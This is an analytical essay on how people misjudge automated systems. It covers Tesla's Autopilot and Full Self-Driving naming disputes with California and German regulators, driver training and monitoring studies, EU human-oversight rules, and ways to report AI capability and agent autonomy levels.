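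McGee is a doubtful example. He had a clear view of the junction for at least 1,000 feet, his foot was on the accelerator, and he only had to look up. The idea fits better when a driver crashes a few seconds after the car returns control without notice, as the Cadillac did halfway through the Westat experiment.

#### The strike on the school in Minab

Blame is harder to assign when no outsider knows what the machine did. The United States and Israel went to war with Iran on 28 February 2026, and a strike killed about 120 children at a school in the Iranian town of Minab. Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (November 2026) reports that Maven, a targeting system made by the software company Palantir, helped the military hit more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. Press reports citing American officials attribute the school strike to old intelligence, ignored warnings and too much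 reliance on AI. The Pentagon had not published its findings by late November.

The companies involved dispute or do not know what part their software played. Palantir says there is no evidence its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (September 2026). Maven reportedly ran Anthropic's model Claude at the time. The Next Web reported in June that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played in the strike.

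A person may well have approved the strike, but approval alone is little evidence of how much that person could check. A thousand targets in a day is one every 86 seconds, though many people presumably worked in parallel and planners may have picked some targets long before, so this rate doesn't show how long anyone spent on the school. If an officer had a minute and an old satellite image, blaming that officer alone would be a good example of a moral crumple zone. If officers had time and ignored a warning, blaming the AI would excuse them. Both accounts are guesses until the Pentagon publishes its findings.

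### One car under two sets of rules

People who misjudge how automated a product is can also assume that it is covered by rules that don't apply to it. Suppose a carmaker tells regulators that its car is Level 2 but tells buyers that it drives itself. The table compares this car with the same car sold under a modest name, and with a car the maker has declared to be Level 4. The state rules are California's.

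| | Level 2, sold as driver assistance | Level 2, sold as self-driving | Level 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| State permit | None | None | One to test the car and another to offer it to the public; carrying paying passengers needs a further permit |
| Crash reports to NHTSA | Serious crashes | Serious crashes | Serious crashes and many minor ones |
| Crash reports to the state's motor vehicle department | None beyond those for any car | None beyond those for any car | Required of companies testing under a permit |
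| Who counts as the driver | The person at the wheel | The person at the wheel | The person in the driver's seat or, if it is empty, whoever switched the system on |
| Traffic offences | The driver gets the ticket | The driver gets the ticket | If there is no human driver, police can send a notice to the manufacturer (since July 2026) |
| Advertising | Little risk | The state or buyers may take the maker to court | The claim is true, within the car's limits |
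| Liability after a crash | Depends partly on what consumers expect | The same, but the advertising can count against the maker | The maker can no longer blame a driver for failing to watch the road |

The first two columns are the same until the row on advertising. Calling the car self-driving doesn't mean it needs a permit, because California's definition of an autonomous vehicle excludes driver assistance that needs a person's control or monitoring. The maker can therefore sell the car as if it were in the last column while regulators treat it as if it were in the first. The maker does risk a lawsuit, or an advertising case like the one California's Department of Motor Vehicles brought against Tesla.

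This gap is documented, because it follows from the definitions, but the claim that companies choose a level to get lighter obligations is an inference. Lambert suspects Tesla of this in the Bay Area, but a company may also declare Level 2 because its software is not good enough to go unsupervised. In that case Level 2 is the correct level, and the advertising needs to change.

A regulator could try to classify a car by what it can do instead of by the manufacturer's label. California's definition depends on whether the technology is capable of driving without a person's control or monitoring, while SAE International's depends on what the manufacturer intends. As Level 2 systems improve, a car might meet California's definition even though its maker still tells owners to watch the road. But "capable" would then need a threshold, such as a rate of failures per mile. Without one, the regulator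 and the company could argue indefinitely about whether the car qualifies.

The difference in crash reporting rules between levels of automation can create misconceptions. Under NHTSA's reporting order, as amended in June 2025, a company must report a Level 2 crash if, for example, someone dies or goes to hospital or an airbag deploys. For Level 3 and above, it must also report many crashes that only damage property. Someone who counts the reports without knowing this will greatly overestimate how often robotaxis crash compared with Level 2 cars.

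Other countries and states have different rules. In Florida, the automated driving system counts as the operator while it is on. This makes the declared level of automation even more important, because the law holds the human in a Level 2 car responsible for obeying every stop sign, while the human in a Level 4 car on the same road may be a passenger.

### Laws that rely on a human supervisor

Level 2 works only if the driver supervises it, and many laws on AI outside cars likewise assume that officials and employees will supervise the systems they use. The best-known example is Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act, which covers "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants or helps decide who gets a loan. Their makers must design them so that people can oversee them effectively. The person in charge must be able to understand what the system can and cannot do, stay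 aware of the temptation to trust its output too much, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system.

The EU has postponed the duties for high-risk AI systems to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that already have their own safety rules (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, July 2026).

Ben Green, who studies governments' use of algorithms, thinks that such laws rest on a mistake. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 policies and made two objections. The first is that people mostly cannot do what the policies ask of them. They accept wrong advice from an algorithm, overrule good advice, and are poor at telling the two apart. The participants in Stewart's experiment who caught less than 15% of errors showed the same weakness. The second objection is that a human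 supervisor makes a bad system look acceptable. An agency can adopt software it would otherwise have rejected and, if something goes wrong, blame the employee who signed off, who becomes a crumple zone in Elish's sense.

The second objection is more serious because it means weak oversight can be worse than none. Suppose a system makes 100 harmful errors a year and a supervisor catches 15 of them, leaving 85. But if the agency, reassured by the supervisor, accepts a cheaper system that makes 120 errors, 102 get through, more than the 100 from the better system with no supervisor. In general, if the supervisor catches a share *c* of the errors, oversight does harm once it leads the agency to accept a system that makes more than *c*/(1 − *c*) extra errors, as a share of the original number. That threshold is about 18% for a supervisor who catches 15% of errors, and 100% for one who catches half.

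The claim that agencies relax their standards in this way is an inference, and it is hard to check because nobody can see which system an agency would have bought under a different law. The first objection has better support, but it does not prove that legislators believed something false. Some may have known that supervisors miss a lot and written the clause anyway because it was the most they could get passed.

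These laws have much in their favor. People do badly at watching a screen for rare failures, but not all supervision is like that. A caseworker who has an hour to review one refused benefit claim, along with the applicant's documents, has information the software lacked and a reason to look for a mistake. Human review also gives the applicant someone to argue with. Even if the reviewer rarely changes the decision, the applicant can ask a person for reasons, and a court can hold the office to them.

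Article 14 also requires makers to build the system so that oversight can work, and a separate article requires the organisations that use it to assign oversight to people with the competence, training and authority to do it. An employer who gives a recruiter 2,000 rejections to approve in one morning would have trouble showing that this was oversight. Green's criticism applies most strongly to rules that require only a human signature.

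Much therefore depends on how regulators interpret the word "effectively". Green proposes that, before adopting an algorithm, an agency should have to show evidence that the kind of oversight it plans works. European regulators could ask for something similar without changing the law. They could have a company plant errors in its system's output, as Stewart did with traffic signs, and count how many the supervisors catch. A supervisor who misses nearly all of them is not overseeing the system effectively.

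## Rules on what automated products may be called

A regulator that thinks a product's name misleads drivers can make the company change the name without waiting for a crash to reach a jury. California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) did this to Tesla, but it took four years and nine months from opening an investigation to announcing that Tesla had complied. In 2026 Germany got Tesla to change a product's name within weeks of talks, because Tesla needed Germany's support to sell the product across the European Union.

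### California's case against "Autopilot"

The California DMV, which licenses companies to make and sell cars in the state, began investigating Tesla's advertising in May 2021. In July 2022 it filed accusations, which are formal charges that can lead to a company losing its licence. The DMV's *Accusation* (2022) against Tesla's dealer licence lists what Tesla published, mainly on its website, on at least five dates between May 2021 and July 2022. The list includes the names "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving Capability", and a claim that Tesla had designed the system for short and long trips "with no action required by the person in the driver's seat". Another passage described a car that would read its owner's calendar, drive to the next appointment and park itself.

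Tesla's website also had a disclaimer saying that the features then available required active supervision and did not make the car autonomous. The DMV answered that the disclaimer contradicted the advertising and so did not make up for it. The Westat experiment gives each side some support. Clear instructions taught nearly all the drivers their role, but the glowing descriptions still inflated their ideas of what the car could handle.

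The California DMV's original accusation against Tesla has a proof of service dated 28 July 2022. The department filed an amended version in November 2023, as Transport Topics' *California Set to Suspend Tesla Sales Over Autopilot* reports. However, the DMV's own *DMV Finds Tesla Violated California State Law* (2025) says the department filed the charges in November 2023, and many news reports repeat this date.

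Tesla tried to have the case dismissed. Claims Journal's *Tesla Must Face Autopilot False Ad Claims by California DMV* (2024) reports Tesla's argument that "capability" referred to what the cars would do after future software updates. Administrative law judge Juliet Cox refused to dismiss the case before the DMV had presented its evidence. She held a five-day hearing from 21 to 25 July 2025 and sent the DMV a proposed decision on 20 November.

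According to Electrek's *FSD false advertising case*, Cox found the name "Autopilot" ambiguous rather than unambiguously false. She found that Tesla was exploiting the ambiguity, since a reasonable person could think that a car on Autopilot does not need their constant, undivided attention. She called "Full Self-Driving" "actually, unambiguously false and counterfactual", although Tesla had argued that no reasonable person would take that name literally.

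She also rejected the argument about the future, because Tesla had written in the present tense. Her reason holds for the sentence about short and long trips, but the passage about the calendar was in the future tense. The present-tense sentence also conflicted with the system's SAE level, which depends on the maker's design intent. A system designed to make whole trips with no action from anyone would be Level 4, but Tesla was selling a Level 2 system. Electrek reports that California found the company was telling the public one thing and the DMV another.

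### The penalty and the deadline

On 16 December 2025 the DMV adopted Cox's findings but reduced her proposed penalty, a 30-day suspension of Tesla's licences to make and sell cars. The DMV permanently stayed the manufacturing suspension, which would have shut Tesla's Californian factory, and gave the company 60 days to deal with the name "Autopilot" before the sales suspension began.

Other reports say 90 days, a figure that the DMV's director, Steve Gordon, gave reporters the same day, according to Mui and Nieves (2025) in *California DMV gives Tesla more time after judge calls for suspending sales*. Both figures are probably right. The Deep Dive's *Tesla Can Still Sell In California… For Now* says that the 60 days ran from the date the order took effect, and such decisions in California normally take effect 30 days after the agency delivers them. That would put the deadline in mid-March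 2026. Electrek's *Tesla avoids 30-day California sales suspension after dropping misleading 'Autopilot' marketing* uses 14 February, which is 60 days from the decision itself. The difference did not matter in the end, because the DMV accepted on 17 February that Tesla had done what it asked.

The order made Tesla's use of the everyday word "Autopilot" depend on an engineering scale that few drivers have read. Tesla could have complied by no longer using the name for anything below Level 3, or by changing the software so that Autopilot operated at Level 3 or higher.

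The threatened sales suspension was large enough to make Tesla comply. Tesla had registered more than 135,000 new cars in California in the first nine months of 2025, so a month's suspension would have lost it roughly 15,000 sales. *Tesla Ordered To Rename Autopilot Or Face Sales Suspension In California* (Stumpf, 2025) quotes Gordon as saying that "leverage via the sales channel was sufficient to get compliance". Cox had seen no reason to expect Tesla to drop the name without a penalty like this. She did not order refunds, because nobody had estimated buyers' losses. Buyers who want money have to sue, and the federal appeals court has blocked their class action for now.

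In January 2026 Tesla stopped offering Autopilot as a separate product in the United States and Canada. It kept "Full Self-Driving", which it had renamed "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)" during the case. The California DMV's *Tesla Takes Corrective Action to Avoid DMV Suspension* (2026) accepts that the new name makes the driver's role clear.

So the name that Cox found ambiguous had to be dropped, while the one she found false, "Full Self-Driving", could stay with "(Supervised)" added. The DMV can defend this because a buyer can overlook a disclaimer elsewhere on a website more easily than a word in the name. But people shorten names. The TechSpot headline about owners who use "Full Self-Driving" for 95% of their trips left out "(Supervised)", and so do most people who say "FSD".

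### Tesla's objections

Tesla sued the DMV even while it was complying with the order. Its complaint, dated 13 February 2026, asks a Los Angeles court to set the order aside (Konnath, 2026, *Tesla Says Calif. DMV 'Baselessly' Called It A False Advertiser*). Tesla had a practical reason to keep fighting after giving up the name, because an official finding of false advertising could help people who sue over crashes, according to Electrek's *Tesla sues California DMV to reverse 'Full Self-Driving' false advertising ruling*. The court had not set a trial date when the press first reported the suit, and it does not seem to have ruled by early December.

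#### Free speech

Tesla says the order violates the First Amendment. The US Supreme Court held in *Central Hudson* (1980) that the amendment protects advertising only if it is truthful and not misleading, so much of Tesla's objection depends on whether the names misled anyone.

The DMV has a stronger argument against "Full Self-Driving" on a Level 2 car than against "Autopilot." The Supreme Court has preferred added explanation to an outright ban when an advertisement is only potentially misleading. A court could agree with Cox that "Autopilot" is ambiguous and still ask why "Autopilot (Supervised)" would not have been enough, since the DMV accepted "(Supervised)" as a fix for "Full Self-Driving," the more misleading name.

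Tesla also argued during the hearing that the Seventh Amendment, which guarantees jury trials in many civil cases, barred the state from trying the case before an administrative judge (Daily Journal's *Tesla says 7th Amendment bans DMV trial over Autopilot advertising* (2025)). In its lawsuit, Tesla claims that the process was unfair and violated the Fourteenth Amendment.

#### Owners who say they knew

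After the decision, Tesla said that "not one single customer came forward" to report a problem with "Autopilot". KTVU's *Tesla faces possible sales ban in California over 'misleading' Autopilot marketing* found owners at charging stations in San Jose who said the name had never fooled them. One explained that drivers who take their hands off the wheel get a "strike", a recorded warning that counts towards a lockout. Drivers probably learn more from reminders every few minutes than from the name.

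Those owners are the people least affected by the name, though. They had already bought the car and used the system, and they were talking to a reporter just after the news had accused Tesla of fooling people. Even so, nearly half of the Tesla owners Mueller and colleagues surveyed were wrong about hands-free driving. Complaints are also a poor measure of this kind of mistake, because someone who wrongly believes the car will stop for a parked lorry has no reason to complain until it fails to stop.

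Tesla makes the same point more carefully in its lawsuit, arguing that the DMV had no evidence of actual confusion and that nobody could buy or use the features without receiving repeated warnings, according to heise online's *Tesla sues California agency over FSD false advertising ruling*. Gear Crushers' *Tesla Appeals California Autopilot Ruling on First Amendment Grounds* adds that the DMV called no consumers as witnesses and only one expert, who was neither a linguist nor a marketing specialist.

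The evidence of confusion was thin in *Benavides* too, but here some of it came from Tesla. Electrek, a harsh critic of Tesla, reports that the company's polling expert found about a third of buyers at least partly confused by the names. "Partly confused" could mean anything from being unsure about lane changes to believing the driver can sleep, but the figure is still hard to reconcile with a claim that there was no evidence. The DMV also did not need to find a victim. Cox wrote that it may "act affirmatively to prevent deceptive advertising", in a passage quoted by the website Attack of the Fanboy.

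#### Late enforcement

Tesla had used the name "Autopilot" since 2014 and "Full Self-Driving Capability" since 2016. The Los Angeles Times article *Tesla's response to the DMV's false-advertising allegations* (2023) quotes Tesla's argument that the DMV knew about both names and said nothing for years, which Tesla took as "implicit approval" and relied on. The argument did not persuade Cox, and Tesla repeated it in the 2026 lawsuit.

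The agency's delay is a weak legal defence, because an agency that acts slowly has not promised never to act. Fairness to Tesla is a better reason for a mild penalty than for letting it keep using the name, and the penalty was mild, since Tesla got a second chance and did not have to pay refunds.

A more serious criticism of the DMV is that it acted slowly. In a letter to the DMV, the Center for Auto Safety and Consumer Watchdog (2019), two American advocacy groups, complained that the department and the Federal Trade Commission had not acted on an earlier request to investigate, and that three Americans had since died. It is unknown whether a different name would have saved any of them. But the DMV did not open its investigation until almost two years after that letter, and by the time of its order the name "Autopilot" had been in use for eleven years, long enough for any effect it had on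 public beliefs to take hold.

### The renaming in Europe

Tesla gave up the name "Full Self-Driving Supervised" in Europe. Germany's transport ministry said in a statement on 6 October 2026 that the name was misleading, because the system does not take over the whole driving task and the driver remains fully responsible. Tesla had offered the replacement, "Tesla Assisted Driving", in September during talks with the transport minister, Steffen Bilger, according to *Tesla drops 'Full Self-Driving' name in Europe after Germany pushback* (Lambert, 2026).

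Tesla accepted the name as part of a bargain in which it also agreed that the system may exceed the speed limit by no more than 10%. The version approved in the Netherlands could reportedly go up to 50% over. Bilger wants drivers across the EU to be able to use the system as soon as possible. The 10% cap will probably matter more to road safety than the name, and because it restricts what the car does, justifying it doesn't require assumptions about what drivers believe.

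TechRadar's *Tesla forced to rename 'misleading' Full Self-Driving technology in the UK* reported on 3 November that the new name applied in the UK as well as the rest of Europe, and quoted Bilger calling the old name only "somewhat misleading". In October, Tesla was still selling the system in the United States as "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)" for $99 a month, and it does not seem to have changed the name there since.

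California and Germany therefore removed different names. Tesla still offered Autopilot packages in Europe in early 2026, according to heise online, after it had dropped the product in North America. In California that spring, Tesla no longer used the "ambiguous" name but sold a product under the "false" one.

### Four ways to write the rule

In 2022, before the DMV's case was decided, California's legislature passed SB 1398, a law specifically about the names and marketing of Level 2 systems. It took effect in January 2023. The DMV had filed its original accusation too early to use the new law, so it relied on older, general rules against misleading car advertisements. Britain, China and the countries that apply the United Nations' vehicle regulations have each chosen a different method.

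| Rule | What it does | When someone checks the wording | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 1398 | Bans names and marketing that would lead a reasonable person to think a Level 2 car is autonomous, or has functions it lacks; requires a clear notice to buyers | After the product is on sale | In force since January 2023 |
| UK, Automated Vehicles Act 2024, Part 4 | Makes it an offence to use reserved terms for vehicles not authorised as self-driving, and to confuse customers about whether a vehicle can drive itself | After the company publishes the claim | Government consulted on the terms in 2025 and planned to implement the Act fully in the second half of 2027 |
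| China, ministry instructions | Tell carmakers not to advertise driver assistance with words such as "self-driving", "autonomous driving" or "smart driving" | Whenever the ministry chooses to intervene | Given in April 2025 |
| UN Regulation 171 | Bars makers from misleading customers about a driver assistance system's abilities or level of automation | As part of approving the system for sale | In force since September 2024 in countries that apply it, which do not include the US |

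SB 1398 has the broadest wording. It covers mistaken beliefs about the driver's role and claims about the car's abilities, such as a suggestion that it will avoid a vehicle moving in from the side when its sensors do not monitor that area. The drawback is that someone has to decide, for each name, what a reasonable person would believe. A company that disagrees can prolong the dispute for years, as the earlier case showed.

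A list of reserved words avoids most of that dispute. If "self-driving" is on the list and the car is not authorised, a seller who uses the term has broken the rule, and the court does not need polling evidence. But companies can invent words faster than governments can list them, which is presumably why the British Act also has the second, broader offence. That offence brings back the question of what people are likely to believe.

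Unlike the other designs, reserving words could make them reliable. If only authorised vehicles may use "self-driving", a passenger who sees the word on a taxi could know that nobody inside needs to supervise. This would help people who overestimate automation and also those who underestimate it, whom a ban on exaggeration does not help. The benefit depends on people learning that the word has a legal meaning, and on journalists and car owners, whom the Act mostly does not bind, using it only in that sense.

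China's approach is the quickest. In April 2025, a few weeks after three people died in a crash involving a Xiaomi car that had been using driver assistance, the industry ministry called in carmakers and told them which words to stop using. It did not have to prove that the words had confused anyone. However, a company has little chance to contest such an instruction, and the public cannot easily see how officials chose the words. Stumpf reports that Tesla had already renamed its system "Intelligent Assisted Driving" in China that March, so the April meeting cannot explain the change, although the authorities had warned carmakers against exaggerated claims in February.

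Under type approval, the system behind UN Regulation 171, a carmaker must satisfy an official body before it can sell a system, so a company in a hurry has a reason to make concessions. American carmakers certify their own vehicles, and regulators have to act afterwards. Yet advance approval alone did not make Tesla change its product's name. Dutch regulators approved the system in April 2026 while it was still called "FSD Supervised" and issued a statement that a car with it "is not self-driving", according to Claims Journal's *Tesla Drops 'Self-Driving' Branding to Appease Europe Regulators* (2026). Tesla changed the name six months later, when it wanted more countries to approve the system.

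The four rules mostly do not apply to owners who film themselves asleep at the wheel. A rule on marketing could cover a chief executive's post about a car on sale today, but a prediction about next year's software is hard to show to be false before then.

### Does a new name change what drivers believe?

Nobody seems to have published a comparison of people's beliefs, or of how well drivers supervise, before and after any of Tesla's renamings. The DMV did not require one. Compliance with its order depended on whether Tesla had stopped using the word, which is easy to check, and not on whether Californians understood the car better.

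The experiments on names give some reason to expect a modest improvement from a new name. But even if it removed the whole gap that Teoh found between "Autopilot" and four other names, up to a third of people might still think it safe to take their hands off the wheel. Some of the gap might also remain, because a new name wouldn't change Tesla's reputation.

The new name "Tesla Assisted Driving" makes clear that people are still involved, but it may not make clear that they have to watch the road, since owners in J.D. Power's 2022 study favoured "assisted driving" for both Level 2 and Level 3.

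The rest of the advertising has hardly changed. Lambert describes Tesla's new German page as a translation of the American one with the name swapped. It still says the car will drive "almost anywhere" under supervision, claims that the system is seven times safer than human drivers, and closes with a section on the autonomous future. The Westat experiment could not separate the effect of a name from that of the material around it, so Tesla may have changed the less important part.

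Requiring a company to use a more modest name may lower its liability without making drivers supervise more carefully. If the same car were sold as "assisted driving," a plaintiff would have less to quote than the victims' side had in *Benavides*. But a clearer name also makes it fairer to blame a driver who ignores it.

Comparing drivers before and after the changes would now be difficult. In North America, Tesla removed Autopilot as a product and moved Full Self-Driving to a monthly subscription at about the same time, so the people using its systems changed along with the names. In Europe, the approved version is more restrictive than the American one. A survey of the general public would have avoided some of these problems at little cost. Surveying about 170 people before the change and 170 different people after it would have given an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 48% to 33%, the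 size of the gap in Teoh's survey.

Researchers can still test the effect of the name alone, because Tesla's German and American pages are otherwise nearly the same. They could show the American page to a random half of a sample and the same page with the name "Tesla Assisted Driving" to the other half, then ask both groups who has to watch the road and what the car will do if a lorry moves into its lane. Participants should be people who have never owned a Tesla, and researchers should first ask them whether they recognise the product, since anyone who does will be influenced by ten years of the name "Autopilot".

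## What corrects mistaken beliefs, and how to report AI capability

A rule on names can change what a carmaker writes, but it does little for drivers who already misjudge the car they own. Researchers have tried to correct these drivers' beliefs with short lessons. Carmakers have also fitted devices that check whether the driver is paying attention, and these work even if the driver's beliefs stay wrong.

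### A lesson about the dashboard

In an IIHS study, 80 volunteers watched videos filmed from the driver's position in a 2017 Mercedes-Benz, and half of them first got a brief orientation to the dashboard icons. One icon, a small steering wheel, is green while the car steers and grey when lane centering is inactive. Many people who got the orientation could tell when the system had stopped steering, while most of the others struggled. But even people who got the orientation often could not explain why it had stopped.

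A driver who sees the grey wheel knows to steer, whatever the cause. Knowing the cause helps the next time, because a driver who understands that the system follows lane markings can get ready before they run out.

The orientation did not solve another problem. Most people in both groups struggled to understand what was happening when a car ahead was still beyond the system's range, although almost everyone understood the display once the system had detected a car. The car icon is grey both when the road is empty and when the system has not yet detected a car ahead. Drivers have to look at the road to tell which, even if they have been taught what the icons mean.

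### Teaching the role instead of the limits

Owner's manuals list situations in which a system may fail, but the lists are long, and drivers forget limits they never encounter. *Training to Support Appropriate Reliance on Advanced Driver Assistance Systems*, DeGuzman's 2023 doctoral thesis, compared this approach with teaching drivers their own responsibilities.

In an online experiment, 62 Canadian drivers each watched about eight minutes of video on adaptive cruise control and lane keeping. One version covered 41 situations in which the systems might not work. The other showed two, each played twice. In one, a driver looks at a phone, a slower car cuts in, and the cars collide. In the replay, the driver is watching the road and brakes in time.

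Before the video, after it, and again four to nine weeks later, the drivers watched 16 dashcam clips and said what they would do with the systems on. Half of the clips called for the driver to take over. People who had seen two failures were about as good at spotting those clips as people who had seen 41. Among drivers who had never used such systems, both videos improved this skill, and the improvement lasted until the follow-up. DeGuzman and Donmez (2022), in *Drivers don't need to learn all ADAS limitations*, published the comparison under a title that gives their conclusion. (ADAS stands for advanced driver assistance systems.)

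Drivers who saw the long list also trusted the systems less even in clips where the systems would have coped. Straight afterwards they leaned towards taking over whether or not they needed to, though this had faded by the follow-up. Of the 16 newcomers who saw the list, seven (44%) became less interested in using the systems, compared with 13% in each of the other groups. That difference is weak evidence, because DeGuzman found no significant link between the type of video and interest.

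Two other newcomers drew the opposite lesson from the list. They said they would feel more comfortable doing something else at the wheel in situations where the system should work, and one compared those situations to a green light. So a list of failures can make some people avoid a system and others trust it too much in situations the list doesn't mention.

How people drive is stronger evidence than what they say about dashcam clips, so DeGuzman put 40 people in a driving simulator. Of these, 13 first watched the list of limits, 13 watched the video about responsibility, and 14 watched neither. For all three groups, an attention monitor showed a red eye after the driver looked away for three seconds and beeped after four. A tablet beside the dashboard offered a scrolling task, and the drivers believed they would earn a bonus for doing it well. Each driver met eight hazards, four of which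 the system could not handle alone.

The table shows how much less often people who had seen the responsibility video looked at the tablet for three seconds or longer.

| Compared with | When | Fewer long glances | Plausible range (95%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No video | Before any sign of a hazard | 75% | 35% to 90% |
| List of limits | Before any sign of a hazard | 65% | 4% to 87% |
| No video | After the first signs of a hazard | 84% | 41% to 96% |

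The responsibility group also took over sooner than the other two groups. The group given the list of limits did no better than the group that saw no video, either in attention or in taking over.

Yet the three groups did not differ significantly in how well they knew the system's limits or how much they trusted it. The responsibility video apparently changed what drivers did without correcting their beliefs about the car. But the groups were so small that the study could have detected only a large difference in beliefs. The video may also have changed something DeGuzman did not measure, such as how vividly people imagined a crash.

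DeGuzman tested people within a few hours of the video, so the effect may not last. The responsibility group did not keep a larger gap to the car ahead, the experiment's overall measure of safety. All 40 people had also seen the system fail in a practice drive, so they may already have known much of what was on the list.

Naming specific failures may still help. Both videos mentioned cars changing lanes ahead, but neither mentioned cars braking suddenly. The responsibility group had 4.7 times the untrained group's odds of preparing for lane changes, but showed no such advantage for sudden braking. *Training benefits driver behaviour while using automation with an attention monitoring system* (2024), the journal version, also reports these benefits. Showing drivers a few failures and what to do about them seems to teach more than a long list of failures.

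Lessons also have to reach people to correct their beliefs. In the AAA Foundation's *Driving with Partial Driving Automation Systems*, researchers put short interactive lessons into a Ford Mustang Mach-E. The car prompted drivers to play them at preset places on a 107-mile route. The researchers chose stretches with light traffic and no merging cars, conditions a carmaker could hardly guarantee for every customer. They did not test whether the lessons improved anyone's driving.

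### Monitoring works whatever the driver believes

The main attraction of driver monitoring is that it makes supervision depend less on what people know. Someone who thinks a Level 2 car drives itself will still hear its warning beep. One kind of monitoring senses whether the driver's hands are on the wheel, and the other uses a camera to follow the driver's eyes or head. According to a University of Leeds report, the hands-off systems sold in North America rely on driver monitoring to send the driver's gaze back to the road.

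The National Transportation Safety Board recommended in 2020 that all new cars with both cruise control and lane keeping should have to monitor the driver. How much this helps depends on how quickly the system reacts. DeGuzman cites AAA tests in which camera systems took between 4.1 and 8.1 seconds on average to react to a driver who looked away. At 100 km/h, a car travels about 115 to 225 metres in that time.

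DeGuzman first set the red eye alarm to appear after two seconds, because crash risk rises when drivers look away for longer than that. People in the pilot tests found it so annoying that the final version waited three seconds. The monitor also missed about 39% of the glances it should have caught. Part of the benefit of the responsibility video may therefore have come from making up for those misses, and the video might add less in a car with a better monitor.

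Every driver in DeGuzman's experiment had monitoring, so the experiment cannot show how well monitoring works by itself. The monitor also checks only the eyes, so it would not have flagged the drivers in Victor and colleagues' test-track experiment who hit an inflatable car they had already seen. Monitoring can catch drivers who look away, but those who watch the road and expect the car to brake still need to learn that it may not.

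### Three rules for reporting AI

These findings may not apply to AI systems other than cars, since nobody seems to have run the same experiments on people who use chatbots or AI agents. Drivers also have one clear job, while a person using AI may be checking facts one minute and approving a payment the next. Still, the results suggest that companies and journalists describing what an AI system can do should say who must supervise it, where it fails, and how well it performs typically as well as at its best.

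#### Say who must supervise

This rule has the most support, from DeGuzman's simulator study and from Czupi and Shi, whose participants understood their role better with plain names and short reminders. Printing "requires human supervision" is probably not enough, because the AutonoDrive drivers knew they had to supervise and still expected too much of the car. DeGuzman's video showed a person failing to supervise and the crash that followed.

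In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that its model Claude had "led" 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February. People supervised this work, but a reader who sees only the estimate might think a quarter of Anthropic's research runs without them. The estimate also rests on ratings by Anthropic's own models, so it depends on what those models count as leading.

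The figure also doesn't mean that research is going much faster. If the 26% measures time, and Claude's share took no time while everything else took as long as before, the work would go about 1.35 times as fast (1 divided by 0.74). According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), Anthropic said in August that Claude wrote a large majority of the code the company merged, but that it did not yet believe its research was moving twice as fast.

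Percentages like these also change meaning as people repeat them. State of AI's *No, 80% of Anthropic's Engineers Haven't Moved to Agents* (2026) describes a post claiming that 80% of Anthropic's engineers had "moved to agents". The original figure was that Claude had written more than 80% of the code Anthropic merged in May. Adding who reviews the code would make this mistake less likely, because readers would see that engineers are still involved.

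#### Say where it fails

The evidence from cars supports this rule only if the list is short. For a chatbot, one useful warning is that it may misread pictures. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., November 2026), a test from Google researchers, gave 18 models 544 questions that most people would find easy. One asks how many coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and letting the models reason for longer helped much less with pictures than with text.

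The warning "Check anything it reads from a picture" is short enough to remember and says what the user should do. It could still lead some people to think they needn't check anything else, as the list did for two of DeGuzman's newcomers. The warning should add that errors happen with text too.

#### Give typical as well as best performance

The same exam shows how much accurate scores can differ depending on what counts as success. The five best models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. They scored 100% when a success on any of several tries counted, but averaged 86% when they had to be right consistently across repeated tries and closely related versions of a question.

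Much of that drop comes from multiplying probabilities. A model that is right 97% of the time, with errors that occur at random, will be right four times in a row only about 89% of the time (0.97 to the power of four). The lower score can therefore reflect the same small error rate over repeated use, without any additional weakness. A person who asks one question has a 3% chance of a wrong answer, while a shop that has the model read 1,000 receipts should expect about 30 mistakes.

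Which figure is typical therefore depends on the use, and a report should give the one that matches it. Neither figure shows how models do on ordinary easy questions, because Kelly and colleagues looked for easy questions that models get wrong. They kept a starting question only if at least one of five earlier models had got it wrong at least once in four tries, and they wanted questions on which a failure would look absurd. "AI fails one easy question in seven" would thus be a bad summary of their results.

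No experiment discussed here tests whether readers judge a system more accurately when they get both its single-try score and its consistency score. A simple experiment could give one group the first score, another the second and a third both, then ask each group how many mistakes they expect in 100 answers.

### An autonomy scale for AI agents

It would be easier to state who supervises an AI agent if there were an agreed scale, as there is for cars. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) proposed one with five levels, each named after the user's role. The last column below uses an invented example, an agent that books a work trip.

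| Level | User's role | How the work is divided | Booking a trip |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | The user directs every action, and the agent acts on command | You tell it to search for flights, then tell it which form to fill in |
| 2 | Collaborator | Both plan and do the work, and the user can edit it or take over at any point | You and the agent work on one itinerary, and you change the hotel yourself |
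| 3 | Consultant | The agent leads, but asks for the user's knowledge and preferences | It plans the trip and asks whether you mind an early flight |
| 4 | Approver | The agent involves the user only when it fails, meets a high risk or needs approval | It books everything, but asks before spending more than a limit you set |
| 5 | Observer | The agent does everything, and the user can only read its logs or switch it off | It books the trip, and you can read what it did |

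Their examples include Devin, an agent that writes software, at Level 4, and The AI Scientist, which carries out research projects, at Level 5. The role names improve on SAE International's because "approver" describes a duty and "conditional driving automation" does not. In Czupi and Shi's experiment, though, most people could not put even plain names in order.

People could misread this scale in several of the ways they misread SAE International's. They may assume that a higher level means a more capable agent, but the levels measure autonomy. An agent that always books the wrong hotel is still Level 5 if people can intervene only by switching it off. People who know the car scale would also overestimate a Level 4 agent's autonomy, because a Level 4 car does not need anyone to take over, while a Level 4 agent stops and waits for a person.

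The scales also use the same names differently. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a review of such scales, includes another in which Level 2 is "AI as a consultant" and Level 3 is "AI as a collaborator". In Feng, McDonald and Zhang's scale, the collaborator comes before the consultant, and both words describe the human. They also call the user at Level 1 an "operator", but list OpenAI's agent Operator as an example of Level 2.

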